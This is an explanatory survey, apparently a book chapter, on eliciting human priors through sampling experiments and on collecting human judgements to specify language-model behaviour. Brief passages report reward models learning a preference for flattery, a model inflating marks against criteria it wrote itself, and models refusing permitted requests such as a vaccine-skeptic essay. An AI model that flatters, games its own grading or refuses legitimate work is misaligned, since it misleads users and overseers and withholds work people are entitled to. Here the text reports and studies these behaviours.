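Statisticians had also long used Markov chains to draw samples from distributions that are too complicated to write down or compute, a method called Markov chain Monte Carlo. A program holds one current object, proposes a slightly different one, and accepts or rejects the change by a rule that makes the chain visit each object in proportion to its probability. In *Markov Chain Monte Carlo with People*, Sanborn and Griffiths proposed letting a person decide whether to accept each change instead.

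The participant sees two objects, the current one x and the proposed one x*, and chooses the one that more likely belongs to some category, such as giraffes. Psychologists have found that people often choose in proportion to relative probability:

P(choose x*) = p(x*) / (p(x*) + p(x)),

where p is the distribution that the person associates with the category. If x* seems twice as probable a giraffe as x, she chooses it two times out of three.

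This formula is also a valid acceptance rule for a Markov chain. Suppose the chain visits each object x with probability p(x), and is as likely to propose x* from x as x from x*. Moves from x to x* then happen at a rate proportional to p(x)·p(x*) / (p(x*) + p(x)). Exchanging x and x* leaves this expression the same, so moves in the two directions are equally frequent and the visiting probabilities don't change. Once the experimenter discards the early choices, the remaining objects the person chose are samples from her own idea of a giraffe.

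To check the method on a category whose distribution they already knew, Sanborn and Griffiths taught people to tell farmed fish from ocean fish by height alone. The farmed fish's heights followed a normal distribution, with a mean of 3.66 or 4.72 cm and a standard deviation of 1.3 or 3.1 mm depending on the group. The ocean fish were equally likely to have any height in the range. Between blocks of training, participants saw two fish and chose the one they thought was farmed. One fish was the current state of a chain and the other was a proposed change to it, so neither was drawn from the farm distribution. Each participant ran three chains from widely separated starting heights.

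The chains recovered the trained means well. They also gave larger standard deviations to the groups that had trained on more variable fish, though the estimates tended to exceed the true values. Sanborn and Griffiths suggest that people may misperceive heights slightly, which would blur the distribution, or may choose less decisively than the formula assumes. Raising each p in the formula to a power γ accounts for decisiveness, and the chain then samples from p^γ instead of p. For a normal distribution, this divides the standard deviation by √γ, so people with a γ of 0.25 would appear to have a category twice as wide as the one they had learned, with its peak in the same place.

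Fifty people took part, but the analysis covers 40. Eight of the others were excluded because their three chains never crossed, a sign that the chains had not converged. The good result therefore describes only the people for whom the procedure ran smoothly. Sanborn and Griffiths then sampled stick figures of giraffes, horses, cats and dogs with nine adjustable dimensions. They had no true distribution to compare the results with, but the average figures looked like the right animals. The method's advantage is clearest in such large spaces, because almost no random stick figure looks like an animal, and asking about the rest would waste questions.

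### Gibbs sampling with people

Choosing between two objects yields at most one bit of information. Gibbs sampling, another standard algorithm, changes one dimension of the object at a time, drawing its new value from that dimension's distribution given all the others. In *Gibbs Sampling with People* (2020), the participant supplies the new value by moving a slider, for example to make a picture of a fruit look more like a strawberry. The next trial starts from the result, and the slider controls another dimension.

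People's answers about one square at a time can reveal a distribution over whole boards. Suppose a board has two squares, each red or white. People who see one red square say the hidden one is red 80% of the time, and people who see a white one say white 80% of the time. Each single-color board must then be four times as probable as each mixed board, so the only distribution that fits gives 0.4 to each single-color board and 0.1 to each mixed one. Griffiths and Kalish point out that iterated learning is also a Gibbs sampler, since it alternates between drawing a hypothesis given the data and drawing data given the hypothesis.

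*Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases* (Kumar, Correa and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to boards of 4 × 4 squares, each red or white. There are 65,536 such boards, too many to ask about one by one. Each participant saw a board with one square covered and chose its colour, and the completed board went to the next participant in the chain with a different square covered. In total, 272 people ran 100 chains for 15 sweeps each, where a sweep covers every square once. The chains began with random boards and moved towards boards with lines, blocks and letter-like shapes. Kumar and colleagues used each board's frequency to estimate its prior probability and kept the 500 most frequent boards.

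Those estimates must be rough for all but the most common boards, because 100 chains of 15 sweeps produce only 1,500 boards. Participants also had to say which colour would make the board follow "a very simple rule", so they could not answer as if they expected a messy board. The resulting distribution therefore reflects what people find simple, which may differ from what they expect to see.

A variant in *Gibbs Sampling with People* puts the same question to several people and passes on the peak or average of their answers. This acts like a very large γ and drives the chain towards the most typical strawberry. It finds a good example faster, but the samples no longer show how much variety people would accept. Language models can also be the respondents. *Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2024) gave GPT-4 the name of an object and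 a colour code with one number missing, had it complete the code, and compared the resulting samples with people's. The mathematics requires only that the answers follow the conditional distribution, but this is a strong assumption for both people and language models.

### Training on descriptions and programs

Kumar and colleagues showed that training a neural network on boards that people find simple is not enough to pass on a human bias. In the game they built, the player starts with one red square uncovered and has to find the others while uncovering as few white squares as possible. A player who expects lines and symmetrical shapes will guess better on boards that have them.

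For comparison, the researchers needed boards with similar statistics that did not come from people. They trained a small neural network to fill in a covered square on the human boards, with over 99% accuracy, and then ran the same chain from random boards with the network in place of the participants. The network's boards had about as many red squares as the human ones, 7.4 on average against 8.4, but looked less orderly.

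People played better on the human boards. Kumar and colleagues then trained a neural network to play by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to earn more reward. The network received a point for each red square and a penalty for each white one. Although it was trained only on human boards, it did better on new machine boards than on new human ones. It had presumably learned local regularities in the boards but not the shapes that people see in them.

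Kumar and colleagues then gave the agent a second job. While it played, it also had to predict a description of the whole board. To get the descriptions, they asked other participants to put the 500 boards into words, and collected between 9 and 12 accounts of each. A language model called RoBERTa converted every account into a list of 768 numbers, and the agent's training loss became

loss = game loss + c · (predicted description − actual description)²,

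averaged over the 768 numbers, with c set to about 0.49 after a search. The agent never needs the descriptions when it plays. They matter only in training, where predicting them pushes the network to represent the board in a way that makes human descriptions easy to recover.

Any extra task might improve an agent, so the argument depends on the comparison conditions. One set of agents had to predict the board square by square. Another had to predict descriptions generated from a template, which listed the row and column of every red square. These descriptions contained the same information as human ones but no concepts such as "U shape". Two more sets were trained with the help of DreamCoder, a system that searches for short programs. It generated instructions for a pen that moves around the board and marks the red squares. In one version, DreamCoder had only basic commands such as "move"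 and "turn left". In the other, it could also store sequences it used repeatedly as new commands, much as people have a word for a shape they often see. The agents had to predict the numbers that represented each board in DreamCoder's own network.

Kumar and colleagues trained 15 agents of each kind. In the table, p is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the agents did equally well on both kinds of board.

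| What the agent also had to predict | Boards on which it did better | p |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Machine | < 0.0001 |
| The board itself | No clear difference | 0.252 |
| Template descriptions | Machine | 0.0016 |
| People's descriptions | Human | < 0.0001 |
| Programs with basic commands only | No clear difference | 0.11 |
| Programs with stored commands | Human | < 0.0001 |

Only agents trained on people's descriptions, or on programs with stored commands, showed the human pattern. Descriptions and these programs both use abstraction. Boards that people could describe briefly also tended to have short programs, but only if DreamCoder could store new commands. DreamCoder had no access to the descriptions, but it arrived at similar concepts by compressing boards that people had chosen. Some of the human bias was therefore already in the boards, in a form that ordinary training did not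 pick up.

The comparisons between agents with different extra tasks are the most convincing, because those agents all shared the same settings. Kumar and colleagues tuned the agent without an extra task separately, and its different batch size and activation function may explain part of its poorer play. The experiments were also much smaller in scale than practical applications. Describing 500 tiny boards cost $1,844, and larger pictures would need far more descriptions. Using programs instead would require someone to invent suitable basic commands for each new domain.

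### Distilling a prior into a network

If researchers can already write a bias down as a prior, they can generate as many training examples from it as they like. McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, used such examples to combine the strengths of Bayesian models and neural networks. Bayesian models can learn the rules of an artificial language from ten or fewer examples but become unworkable on large amounts of real text, whereas neural networks handle real text well but need many examples.

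McCoy and Griffiths use a prior over formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow an exact rule. For example, the rule (AB)+ allows AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. A probabilistic model assembles these rules from a list of basic operations and gives a higher probability to rules that need fewer operations. McCoy and Griffiths then draw thousands of languages from this prior and use them for meta-learning, in which a network is trained on many tasks so that it can learn a new one from less data.

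The method, model-agnostic meta-learning, searches for good starting weights. In each round, the algorithm briefly trains a copy of the network on strings from one language, then tests it on other strings from that language. It then changes the original network's starting weights in the direction that would have lowered the copy's test error. After 25,000 rounds, the starting weights should let the network quickly learn any language that is probable under the prior. The network is an LSTM, which reads a sequence one symbol at a time and carries a memory from each step to the next.

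McCoy and Griffiths tested the network on 56 languages not used in its meta-learning. With the same number of examples, it scored close to the Bayesian learner from which they had taken the approach. An ordinary LSTM needed about ten times as many examples as the Bayesian learner to reach a given score. The network was also much faster, taking at most two and a half minutes per language, while the Bayesian program took between a minute and a week. It could therefore also be trained on 8.5 million words that English-speaking parents had said to their children. After this training, it did better than an ordinary network at recursion, the nesting of phrases inside phrases, and at priming, the tendency of a recently heard pattern to make a similar one more likely.

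The earlier two-feature model shows what starting weights can and cannot do. In its training data, x1 always equals x2, so gradient descent determines w1 + w2 but leaves w1 − w2 at its starting value. Suppose that the target in every task is c·x1, that c varies across tasks around an average of 1, and that x1 and x2 vary separately in the test sets. Meta-learning will then favour starting weights with w1 − w2 = 1, such as (1, 0). For a new task with c = 1, the network ends at (1, 0) and ignores x2, as intended. For a task with c = 3, it ends at (2, 1) and relies on x2. A prior that fixed w2 at 0 and left w1 open would give (3, 0).

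Here the starting point stores one good guess instead of the prior's general rule. Networks with several layers can store more than a guess. For example, if the model computes w2 as a product u·v and both factors start at zero, gradient descent never changes either of them, because the gradient for each is proportional to the other factor. With these starting weights, the model ignores x2 in every task. How much of a prior survives distillation therefore depends on the network and the training procedure.

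Tarshish and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"*, argue that very little of the Bayesian prior survives in the distilled network. A Bayesian learner weighs the prior against the data throughout learning. In the distilled network, the prior shapes only the initial weights. The network then minimises the ordinary prediction error on each new language, with no term for the prior. If training goes on for long enough, nothing prevents the network from overfitting, or fitting the training strings ever more closely at the expense of new ones.

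In the original experiments, training on a new language stopped after 6 to 15 passes through the examples. Well and colleagues took one of the published networks and extended this to 55 passes, with 10 or 100 training strings per language. In all 56 languages, the training error kept falling while the error on a million test strings rose to some degree. The rise was smallest in languages with so few common strings that the training set contained most of the test strings. In one of these, nearly 96% of the test strings were "a" or "aa", both of which were in the training set.

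Stopping training early is arguably part of the bias, since it keeps the weights near their starting point and so favours hypotheses close to it. Mathematicians have proved a version of this for linear regression with a normal prior. Well and colleagues respond that nobody has extended the proof to these networks and languages, and that a fixed number of passes cannot balance fit to the data against closeness to the starting point as the theory describes.

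They also question the score, which compares only the 25 most frequent strings of the language with the network's 25 most frequent. Many of those strings are in the training data. For a stricter test, they used the language in which n copies of A precede n copies of B. After training on 1,000 strings, the longest with n = 16, the network got a perfect score. It correctly predicted where strings end up to n = 38, more than twice the length it had seen, but was wrong for every longer string. Training on 100 times as much data raised the limit only to 45. The Bayesian learner had found the actual rule and would be right for any n.

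Strings beyond n = 38 make up about two in ten million in this language, so the network's failure on them has little practical importance. It does weaken the claim that the network has acquired the prior, because a learner that favours short rules should have found this one. The network's average error per symbol was 0.306, when the best attainable is 0.273, and since rare strings contribute almost nothing to that average, the gap must come from ordinary ones. Well and colleagues compare the network with the Bayesian learner, not with an untreated LSTM, so their results don't challenge the tenfold reduction in the examples needed. The evidence supports distillation as a way to give a network a useful starting point, but not as a way to make it weigh evidence as a learner with the original prior would.

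McCoy and Griffiths took their prior from a theory about how people represent rules, with operations mostly borrowed from computer science. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) instead fits the prior to people's answers. Its system expresses candidate concepts as phrases in ordinary language and translates each into a short Python program, whose output it can compare with the examples. A small adjustable network on top of a large language model sets the prior probability of each phrase, and training changes these probabilities until the system's judgements match those of human participants, who never have to describe their reasoning. Because the prior remains an explicit part of the calculation, the objection from Well and colleagues does not apply. However, the system has to search through concepts for every new problem, and it can use only concepts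 that someone could put into a phrase and a program.

### Training on human similarity judgements

Photographs are harder to capture in rules, so researchers in computer vision often ask people simply which pictures are alike. In the usual task, a person sees three images and picks the odd one out. A vision model represents each image as a list of numbers, from which one can calculate a similarity S for every pair. The model's probability of calling image k the odd one out is then

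exp(S_ij) / (exp(S_ij) + exp(S_ik) + exp(S_jk)),

where i and j are the other two images.

An odd-one-out task might show a dog on a lawn, a cat on a sofa and a garden chair on a lawn. A model that relies on backgrounds might give the dog and the chair a similarity of 3, the dog and the cat 2, and the cat and the chair 1. It would then pick the cat as the odd one out with a probability of 67% and the chair with only 24%. Most people would pick the chair. Training the model on their answers raises the similarity of the two animals and lowers that of the two lawn pictures. This reduces the model's reliance on backgrounds, a shortcut that its accuracy on the original labels might never have revealed.

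The largest effort of this kind is *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), which Muttenthaler and colleagues later published in *Nature*. They start by observing that people organise things at several levels at once. For example, a poodle differs from a spaniel, but both are dogs, and dogs have more in common with fish than with lorries. Vision models tend to capture the fine distinctions but miss the broad ones.

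There are far fewer human judgements than images, so Muttenthaler and colleagues worked in two stages. They first adjusted a teacher model until its odd-one-out choices resembled people's. They then applied the teacher to a much larger collection of images and fine-tuned other pretrained models to reproduce the similarities it found. They tested the models on Levels, a new set of human judgements they collected, with separate questions for broad categories, fine distinctions and the boundaries between classes. The fine-tuned models' choices matched people's more closely, and the models tended to be uncertain on the same questions as people. They also did better on several ordinary machine-learning tasks, including classification from few examples and classification of images unlike those in training.

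The gains on ordinary tasks matter most for choosing between models, because the training aimed directly at agreement with people and was expected to improve it. These gains suggest that human similarity judgments contain information about the world that the original training missed. However, the two-stage design risks spreading errors, because the other models learn any mistakes the teacher model makes in predicting people's judgments, and no one has asked people about most of those images.

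### When a human-like bias helps

The boards experiment shows that a human bias can hurt performance as much as it helps. The agents that learned from people's descriptions improved on human boards but did worse on machine boards than the agent without an extra task (p = 0.021). Which agent is better depends on which kind of board it will face in use.

The two-hypothesis chain illustrates how much a bias can help or hurt. Suppose a learner has a prior of 0.95 for A and sees one datum that is right 90% of the time. Her best choice is A, whatever she sees. If A is true in 95% of cases, she is right 95% of the time, while a learner who follows only the datum is right 90% of the time. If A is true in only half of the cases, she is right 50% of the time and the other learner is still right 90% of the time. The bias therefore adds 5 percentage points of accuracy when it fits the world and subtracts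 40 when it does not. More data would shrink both the gain and the loss, except where, as in the two-feature model, the data provide no evidence on the question.

Human biases are most likely to suit a learning task when people made the thing to be learned. Generations of learners have shaped languages, and people design tools, signs and buildings to be recognisable to other people. There is no such reason to trust people's expectations about how proteins fold or how financial markets behave.

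Training a network on people's judgements can pass on their errors, as the experiment with the bars shows. Eight families of students began with a falling line, which was the true relation, but by the ninth student at least five families had replaced it with a rising one. A network trained on the final answers would have learned the students' bias accurately and got the bars wrong. Similarity judgements have the same weakness. To most people a death cap looks much like an edible mushroom, and a model that learned to see the two as alike would be worse at telling poisonous mushrooms from edible ones. A mycologist's judgements would help there, so the choice of participants affects which biases the network learns. Studies that recruit students or online workers measure what those people have in common, which rarely includes specialist knowledge.

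People also do not endorse every bias that these methods can find. A chain that asked participants to adjust a face until it looked like a typical criminal would converge as readily as one about giraffes, but it would converge on a prejudice. Participants answer one small question at a time and never see the distribution their answers produce. Sampled biases therefore need the same review as elicited priors before anyone trains a model on them. A simple way to review them would be to show participants the boards, faces or curves that their chains produced.

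## Collecting judgements about how language models should behave

When someone asks a language model whether a universal basic income would help the economy, it can argue either way, set out both sides or decline to take a position. Its training text contains replies of every kind, so people have to judge which one it should give. Most of their judgements are requirements for how the model should behave rather than beliefs about the world. Researchers collect them in four main forms.

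| Form | What people see | What they give back | Main loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparisons | Two replies to one prompt | A choice | The reasons for the choice |
| Interviews by a language model | Questions that depend on their earlier answers | Answers in their own words | Anything the questions did not touch |
| Scoring criteria | A prompt, sometimes with sample replies | Conditions worth a number of points | Qualities the writer did not foresee |
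| Written principles | Draft rules, or replies that such rules would govern | Proposals, votes or rankings | How to decide particular cases |

### Pairwise comparisons

In a pairwise comparison, a person reads two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one. Researchers usually convert many such choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model. It assigns reply A a score u_A and reply B a score u_B, and assumes that people choose A with probability

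P(A over B) = exp(u_A) / (exp(u_A) + exp(u_B)).

This is the choice rule that Sanborn and Griffiths used with their giraffes, with exp(u) in place of p.

Suppose 75% of people choose reply A over reply B. The odds are 3 to 1, so the two scores differ by ln 3, or about 1.10. If 60% choose B over a third reply, C, those scores differ by ln 1.5, or about 0.41. The model then predicts that people would choose A over C with odds of 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 to 1, or about 82% of the time, even if nobody has compared the two. In practice, a neural network called a reward model learns to predict the score from the text of a reply, and developers train the language model towards replies with high scores.

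The 75% figure could mean that everyone chooses A three times out of four, or that three quarters of people always choose A and the rest always choose B. Both cases produce the same scores. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the data, such as who is choosing. It proves that when there is hidden context, Bradley–Terry learning ranks replies by their Borda count, a voting rule that orders options by how often they beat the others.

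The Borda count can give the highest score to one reply even when a majority prefers another. Suppose that 60% of people rank three replies A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. If every pair is compared equally often, A wins 60% of its comparisons, B wins 70% and C wins 20%. B therefore gets the highest score, although most people put A first. The fitted model predicts that 58% of people would choose B over A, but 60% chose A.

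B may well be a good compromise, since nobody ranks it last, but nobody decided to compromise. Without C, A would have won by 60 to 40, so the result depends on C, which nobody ranks first, and on whoever included it. The scores also don't measure how strongly people feel. They would be the same if the majority hardly cared and the minority found A insulting.

Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* that reward models, which learn from large and noisy collections of judgements, can also pick up unintended patterns in the labels, including a preference for flattery. A single score does not reveal whether a model has learned such patterns.

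### Interviews by a language model

A few choices rarely show what someone would want in a new case. A person who picks articles about tennis may follow the professional circuit or may want to improve their serve. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had a language model ask people about their preferences. In their method, generative active task elicitation, the model writes each question based on the conversation so far. It may ask an open question or a yes-or-no question, or invent a borderline example for the person to judge.

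Li and colleagues recruited 388 people, and GPT-4 interviewed each of them for five minutes. Some described which articles they would like to read, some said when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and some explained what should count as a valid email address. GPT-4 then read the transcripts and predicted each person's decisions on new cases, giving a probability for every answer. The researchers measured how much and how quickly the interview raised the probability of the answer the person gave.

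The main alternative to interviews was to have people write a paragraph about their preferences. Interviews led to better final predictions than these paragraphs in six of ten comparisons, and in seven of ten when speed counted too. Yes-or-no questions did better than the paragraphs in all three domains, though the moral domain had too few participants for a firm conclusion. For articles, the researchers also had people label examples from a news collection, chosen either at random or from varied clusters. Interviews did better than both kinds of labelling, and people generally found interviews less tiring than writing a paragraph.

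The email task shows how a written statement can mislead. One participant wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, but later accepted "user@domain.edu". On average, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with the written paragraphs on email than with no information, although the difference could be due to chance. An interviewer can expose such a mismatch by asking about a borderline address before anyone builds a system on the stated rule.

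Interviews might also change the preferences they are supposed to record. Li and colleagues checked by comparing the later decisions of people who had been interviewed with those of people who had written a paragraph, and found no shift. A harder problem is that the same model generates the questions and interprets the answers, so a detail it wrongly treats as irrelevant will be left out of both. Daee and colleagues calculated the expected value of each question, whereas Li and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to generate an informative one. Li and colleagues suggest adding an explicit measure of uncertainty, and expect that larger models may generate better questions.

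The researchers also tried replacing the participants with GPT-4 playing invented characters. This worked fairly well for articles and email addresses but not for moral judgements, where people's answers matter most. Even a perfect interview describes only one person, so a developer who interviews a thousand people still has to decide what the model should do when their answers conflict.

### Scoring criteria written by experts

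The average user's opinion is a poor standard for medical advice. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) tests models on health conversations against criteria that physicians wrote for each one. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which describes a similar Chinese test, reports that 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a literature survey, says the physicians came from 60 countries.

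Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, as *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) explains. Negative points go to things that a reply should not do. A language model decides separately whether the reply meets each criterion, and the score is

(points for all criteria met) / (sum of the positive points).

The weights might work as follows if a user describes chest pain. Telling the user to call an ambulance earns 10 points, explaining clearly why chest pain can be serious earns 6, and asking how long the pain has lasted earns 4. Suggesting that it is only indigestion loses 8. A reply that recommends an ambulance and explains the danger, but also mentions indigestion as the likely cause, scores (10 + 6 − 8)/20 = 40%. A reply that explains the danger and asks how long the pain has lasted, but never mentions an ambulance, scores 10/20 = 50%.

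Few doctors would prefer the second reply. The physician could give the ambulance criterion more weight or require it for any credit, but would have to foresee the problem first. *ClinConsensus* has 30 criteria per case and gives no credit to a reply that falls below a threshold of 10. This prevents a model from getting credit for just a few easy points, but a reply can still reach the threshold without mentioning the ambulance.

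*GAPS* (2025), which presents a rival test, objects that HealthBench's weights have no stated rationale and no formal link to medical evidence. Its own criteria are generated automatically from clinical guidelines. This makes each criterion easier to justify, but guidelines offer less than the judgement of HealthBench's physicians on matters such as how to speak to a frightened patient.

Physicians also disagree about whether a reply meets a written criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 of the physicians, who applied 34 shared criteria to model replies. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. They answered "met" 77% of the time, and two doctors answering at random at that rate would disagree on about 35% of cases (2 × 0.77 × 0.23). The criteria and the doctors' training therefore removed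 only about a third of the disagreement expected by chance.

HealthBench measured agreement between physicians at 55% to 75%, and agreement between physicians and its grading model, GPT-4.1, fell in the same range. The grader's macro F1, which weights met and unmet criteria equally, was 0.709 out of 1. A developer can therefore use the model to grade in place of a physician without losing much consistency, but cannot expect it to resolve the physicians' disagreements.

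Little of the disagreement comes from some physicians being stricter than others. Differences between physicians explain 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts, and removing the votes of seven outliers lowered disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points. The criterion being applied explains 15.8%. The other 81.8% depends on the particular case, and this figure includes real differences in quality between replies as well as disagreement over the same reply.

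When a conversation lacked context or had ambiguous wording, the odds that doctors disagreed were 2.55 times as high as in conversations with no uncertainty. Genuine medical uncertainty barely changed the odds (1.01 times as high). Perhaps doctors can agree that the evidence is unclear but make different guesses about an unstated age or symptom. Test writers could supply such details, but this would reduce disagreement only slightly, because missing information explains only about 3% of the variation.

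Other professions now have similar tests. *PRBench* (2025) covers law and finance, and its finance criteria include whether another professional could check and reproduce the work. Its legal experts used the extremes of the points scale more often than its financial experts did. In *LexRubric* (2026), experts write criteria for open-ended legal questions. Each criterion must make sense on its own, and no two may test the same legal point. Three experts work on each question in turn and are each paid $44.10 to $73.50, so a question costs about $132 to $221.

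*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of such tests, reports two findings against saving money by having a language model write the criteria. In one benchmark, automatic judges were about 27% more accurate with experts' criteria than with a model's. In another, a model gave inflated marks when it scored against criteria it had written, which did not happen with criteria written by people.

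Experts' criteria may still capture less of their judgement than a simple choice does. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising lawyers assess work on the same 30 legal tasks both by applying criteria and by choosing between pieces of work. Legal memos have no objective measure of quality, and winning a case proves little about the brief, so the researchers created differences in quality themselves. They prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to produce work at three levels of quality for each task, after a lawyer with over 30 years of experience had judged such differences realistic.

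The lawyers' comparisons closely matched the intended order, with an average rank correlation of 0.908, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlation for their scores on the criteria was 0.150, little better than a random order. Comparing also took less than half as long as scoring. Language models acting as judges showed the same pattern.

This is strong evidence that a detailed list of criteria is not necessarily more accurate, but it covers only one set of criteria and one way of making work worse. If all three versions contained the points on the list and differed only in how well they argued them, they would score the same on the criteria. A lawyer comparing two memos can respond to the quality of the argument without defining it. However, a developer can use the criteria to see what to fix, which the comparison does not show.

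### Public input to written principles

Some criteria apply to only one prompt, whereas a specification is meant to cover all prompts with general principles. Developers have begun to ask the public what those principles should be. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project used a method they called Collective Constitutional AI, in which they invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals, then trained a model on the resulting rules.

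OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the company's specification, the Model Spec, as an evolving document of background values and explicit rules. By February 2025, OpenAI had been running pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) describes a fuller exercise with about 1,000 people in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, and all could read English.

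Each participant saw 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people's values differ. Without reading the Model Spec, they ranked four possible replies to each prompt and explained their choices. A reasoning model was then given the Model Spec and ranked the same replies, and its rankings agreed with people's about 80% of the time. OpenAI found high agreement on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

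The 80% is hard to interpret because it measures agreement between the public and one model's interpretation of the Model Spec. As OpenAI acknowledges, the ranking model had already learned from data on human preferences, so it may have agreed with people for reasons unrelated to the document. A different model could also interpret the same principles differently.

OpenAI tried two procedures for turning the gaps into proposals. In the automated one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes and kept those that brought the ranking model's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher noticed, for example, that participants would want a model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated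 procedure missed. However, the second procedure would be impractical with a million participants, because one researcher could not read all their responses.

Staff then reviewed the proposals internally, also considering safety policy, risks that no single conversation would reveal, and changes already under way. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the exercise, describes one change in detail. The old wording allowed general persuasive political content unless it exploited the characteristics of a person or group. The new wording allows political content for a broad audience, with the same exception, and adds that this applies regardless of topic, politician or party.

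That change mostly clarified an existing rule. By the same account, many participants also wanted political content tailored to particular audiences, which OpenAI refused because of the danger of targeting individuals on a mass scale. A large share supported erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI postponed until it had better safeguards. Caution is reasonable in both cases, since people ranking four replies are not thinking about what happens when millions of users receive them. But participants could only inform the specification, not decide it. OpenAI chose the prompts, the method and the final changes, and it did not show participants the final proposals to check that they matched what participants had meant.

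*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) later used other answers from the same participants. For each prompt, they had rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this), and could add their own. Removing unusable entries left about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. The researchers published a full version, which keeps contradictory criteria, and a core version, which has at most four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt.

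In the full version, a criterion that a reply meets contributes

(average rating) × (number of raters)^(1/4)

to the score. Sixteen people with an average rating of 5 thus contribute 5 × 2 = 10 points. Someone who adds a criterion and rates it 10 also contributes 10 points, and nobody else had the chance to object, because participants did not see one another's additions. If eight people rate a criterion +10 and eight rate it −10, it contributes nothing, as if no one cared about it.

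The core version removes conflict in a different way, by leaving out questions on which people differed. In one prompt, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. Participants wanted the model to state a clear moral objection, and they also wanted a neutral tone that did not scold. The core version includes neither criterion. It reasonably asks for a warning about the law, a challenge to the stereotype and the business case for women in leadership, and rules out job advertisements aimed at men.

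To test the criteria, Hitzig and colleagues had 982 people, 297 of them new to the study, rank fresh replies to 140 of the prompts. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring reply a little over 60% of the time. The core criteria predicted the whole group's average ranking as well as the full set did, ordering 76% of pairs correctly compared with 75%. A test against the average cannot measure how well the core criteria serve people whose opinions are far from it.

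### Conflicts and gaps in written principles

Even if everyone approved a set of principles, someone would have to apply them to cases that their writers never considered. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, searched for such cases. They drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and had language models write requests that put the two values in each pair in conflict. In one request, a user about to address the board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to the cloud will halve IT costs.

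Zhang and colleagues put more than 300,000 such requests to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Another model scored how strongly each reply favoured each of the two values, from 0 to 6. They measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the scores for whichever value divided the models more. Scores of 1, 1, 1, 5 and 5 from five models, for instance, have a standard deviation of about 1.96. They counted 1.5 or more as high disagreement.

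Models from different companies may disagree only because the companies want different things, so five OpenAI models that all had the same Model Spec provide better evidence. If their replies differ greatly and the principles are clear, at least one reply should comply. Three judge models, deciding by majority, found that all five models failed to comply on 1.1% of randomly chosen requests and 5.1% of requests where the five disagreed strongly. Across narrower bands of disagreement, the rate rose from 0.7% to 9.7%.

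Some of these failures come from contradictions between principles. When a user asks for risky information that might serve legitimate research, helping can break the safety rules, while refusing can break the instruction to assume good intentions. In other cases the principles are too loose to determine which reply is better, a problem much like underspecification in training. When a user in danger asked how to build weapons for self-defence, all five models refused to explain how to make a gun. Some also suggested safer forms of protection, while others only refused, and the judges passed them all.

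The judges also had trouble applying the principles consistently. Their Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.42. For example, when a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, the judge o3 accepted the resulting plan because nothing in it was false, while Claude Sonnet 4 rejected it because leaving out well-established science made it inaccurate. The Model Spec required accuracy but did not make clear whether an omission violates that requirement.

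The number of failures therefore depends on how many judges must object. In the band with the most disagreement, all five models failed on 9.7% of requests by majority vote, but on 49.4% if one judge's objection was enough. The requests were also designed to cause trouble, so neither figure applies to ordinary use. The study is better evidence of where the principles are unclear than of how often models break them.

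Looking only for disagreement also misses mistakes that the models share. For example, all five refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues think this broke the Model Spec's rule about presenting views from across the spectrum, though one could also defend the refusal on grounds of accuracy.

The writers of a specification can add definitions and examples where such tests reveal a problem. Until they do, vague or conflicting principles give a lot of discretion to the annotators who rank replies and to the algorithms that learn from the rankings, as *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out. People who approved the principles may never learn what choices resulted.

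### Averaging judgements and keeping disagreement visible

A model has to give some reply, so even a developer who values every opinion needs a way to combine them. Combining opinions also helps remove individual mistakes. In the legal study by Yang and colleagues, a single comparison matched the intended order only 67% of the time, yet the order recovered from all the comparisons was nearly perfect. Each task had 51 comparisons on average, or about 17 for each pair of quality levels. If the lawyers' errors were independent, the majority of 17 comparisons would be right about 93% of the time.

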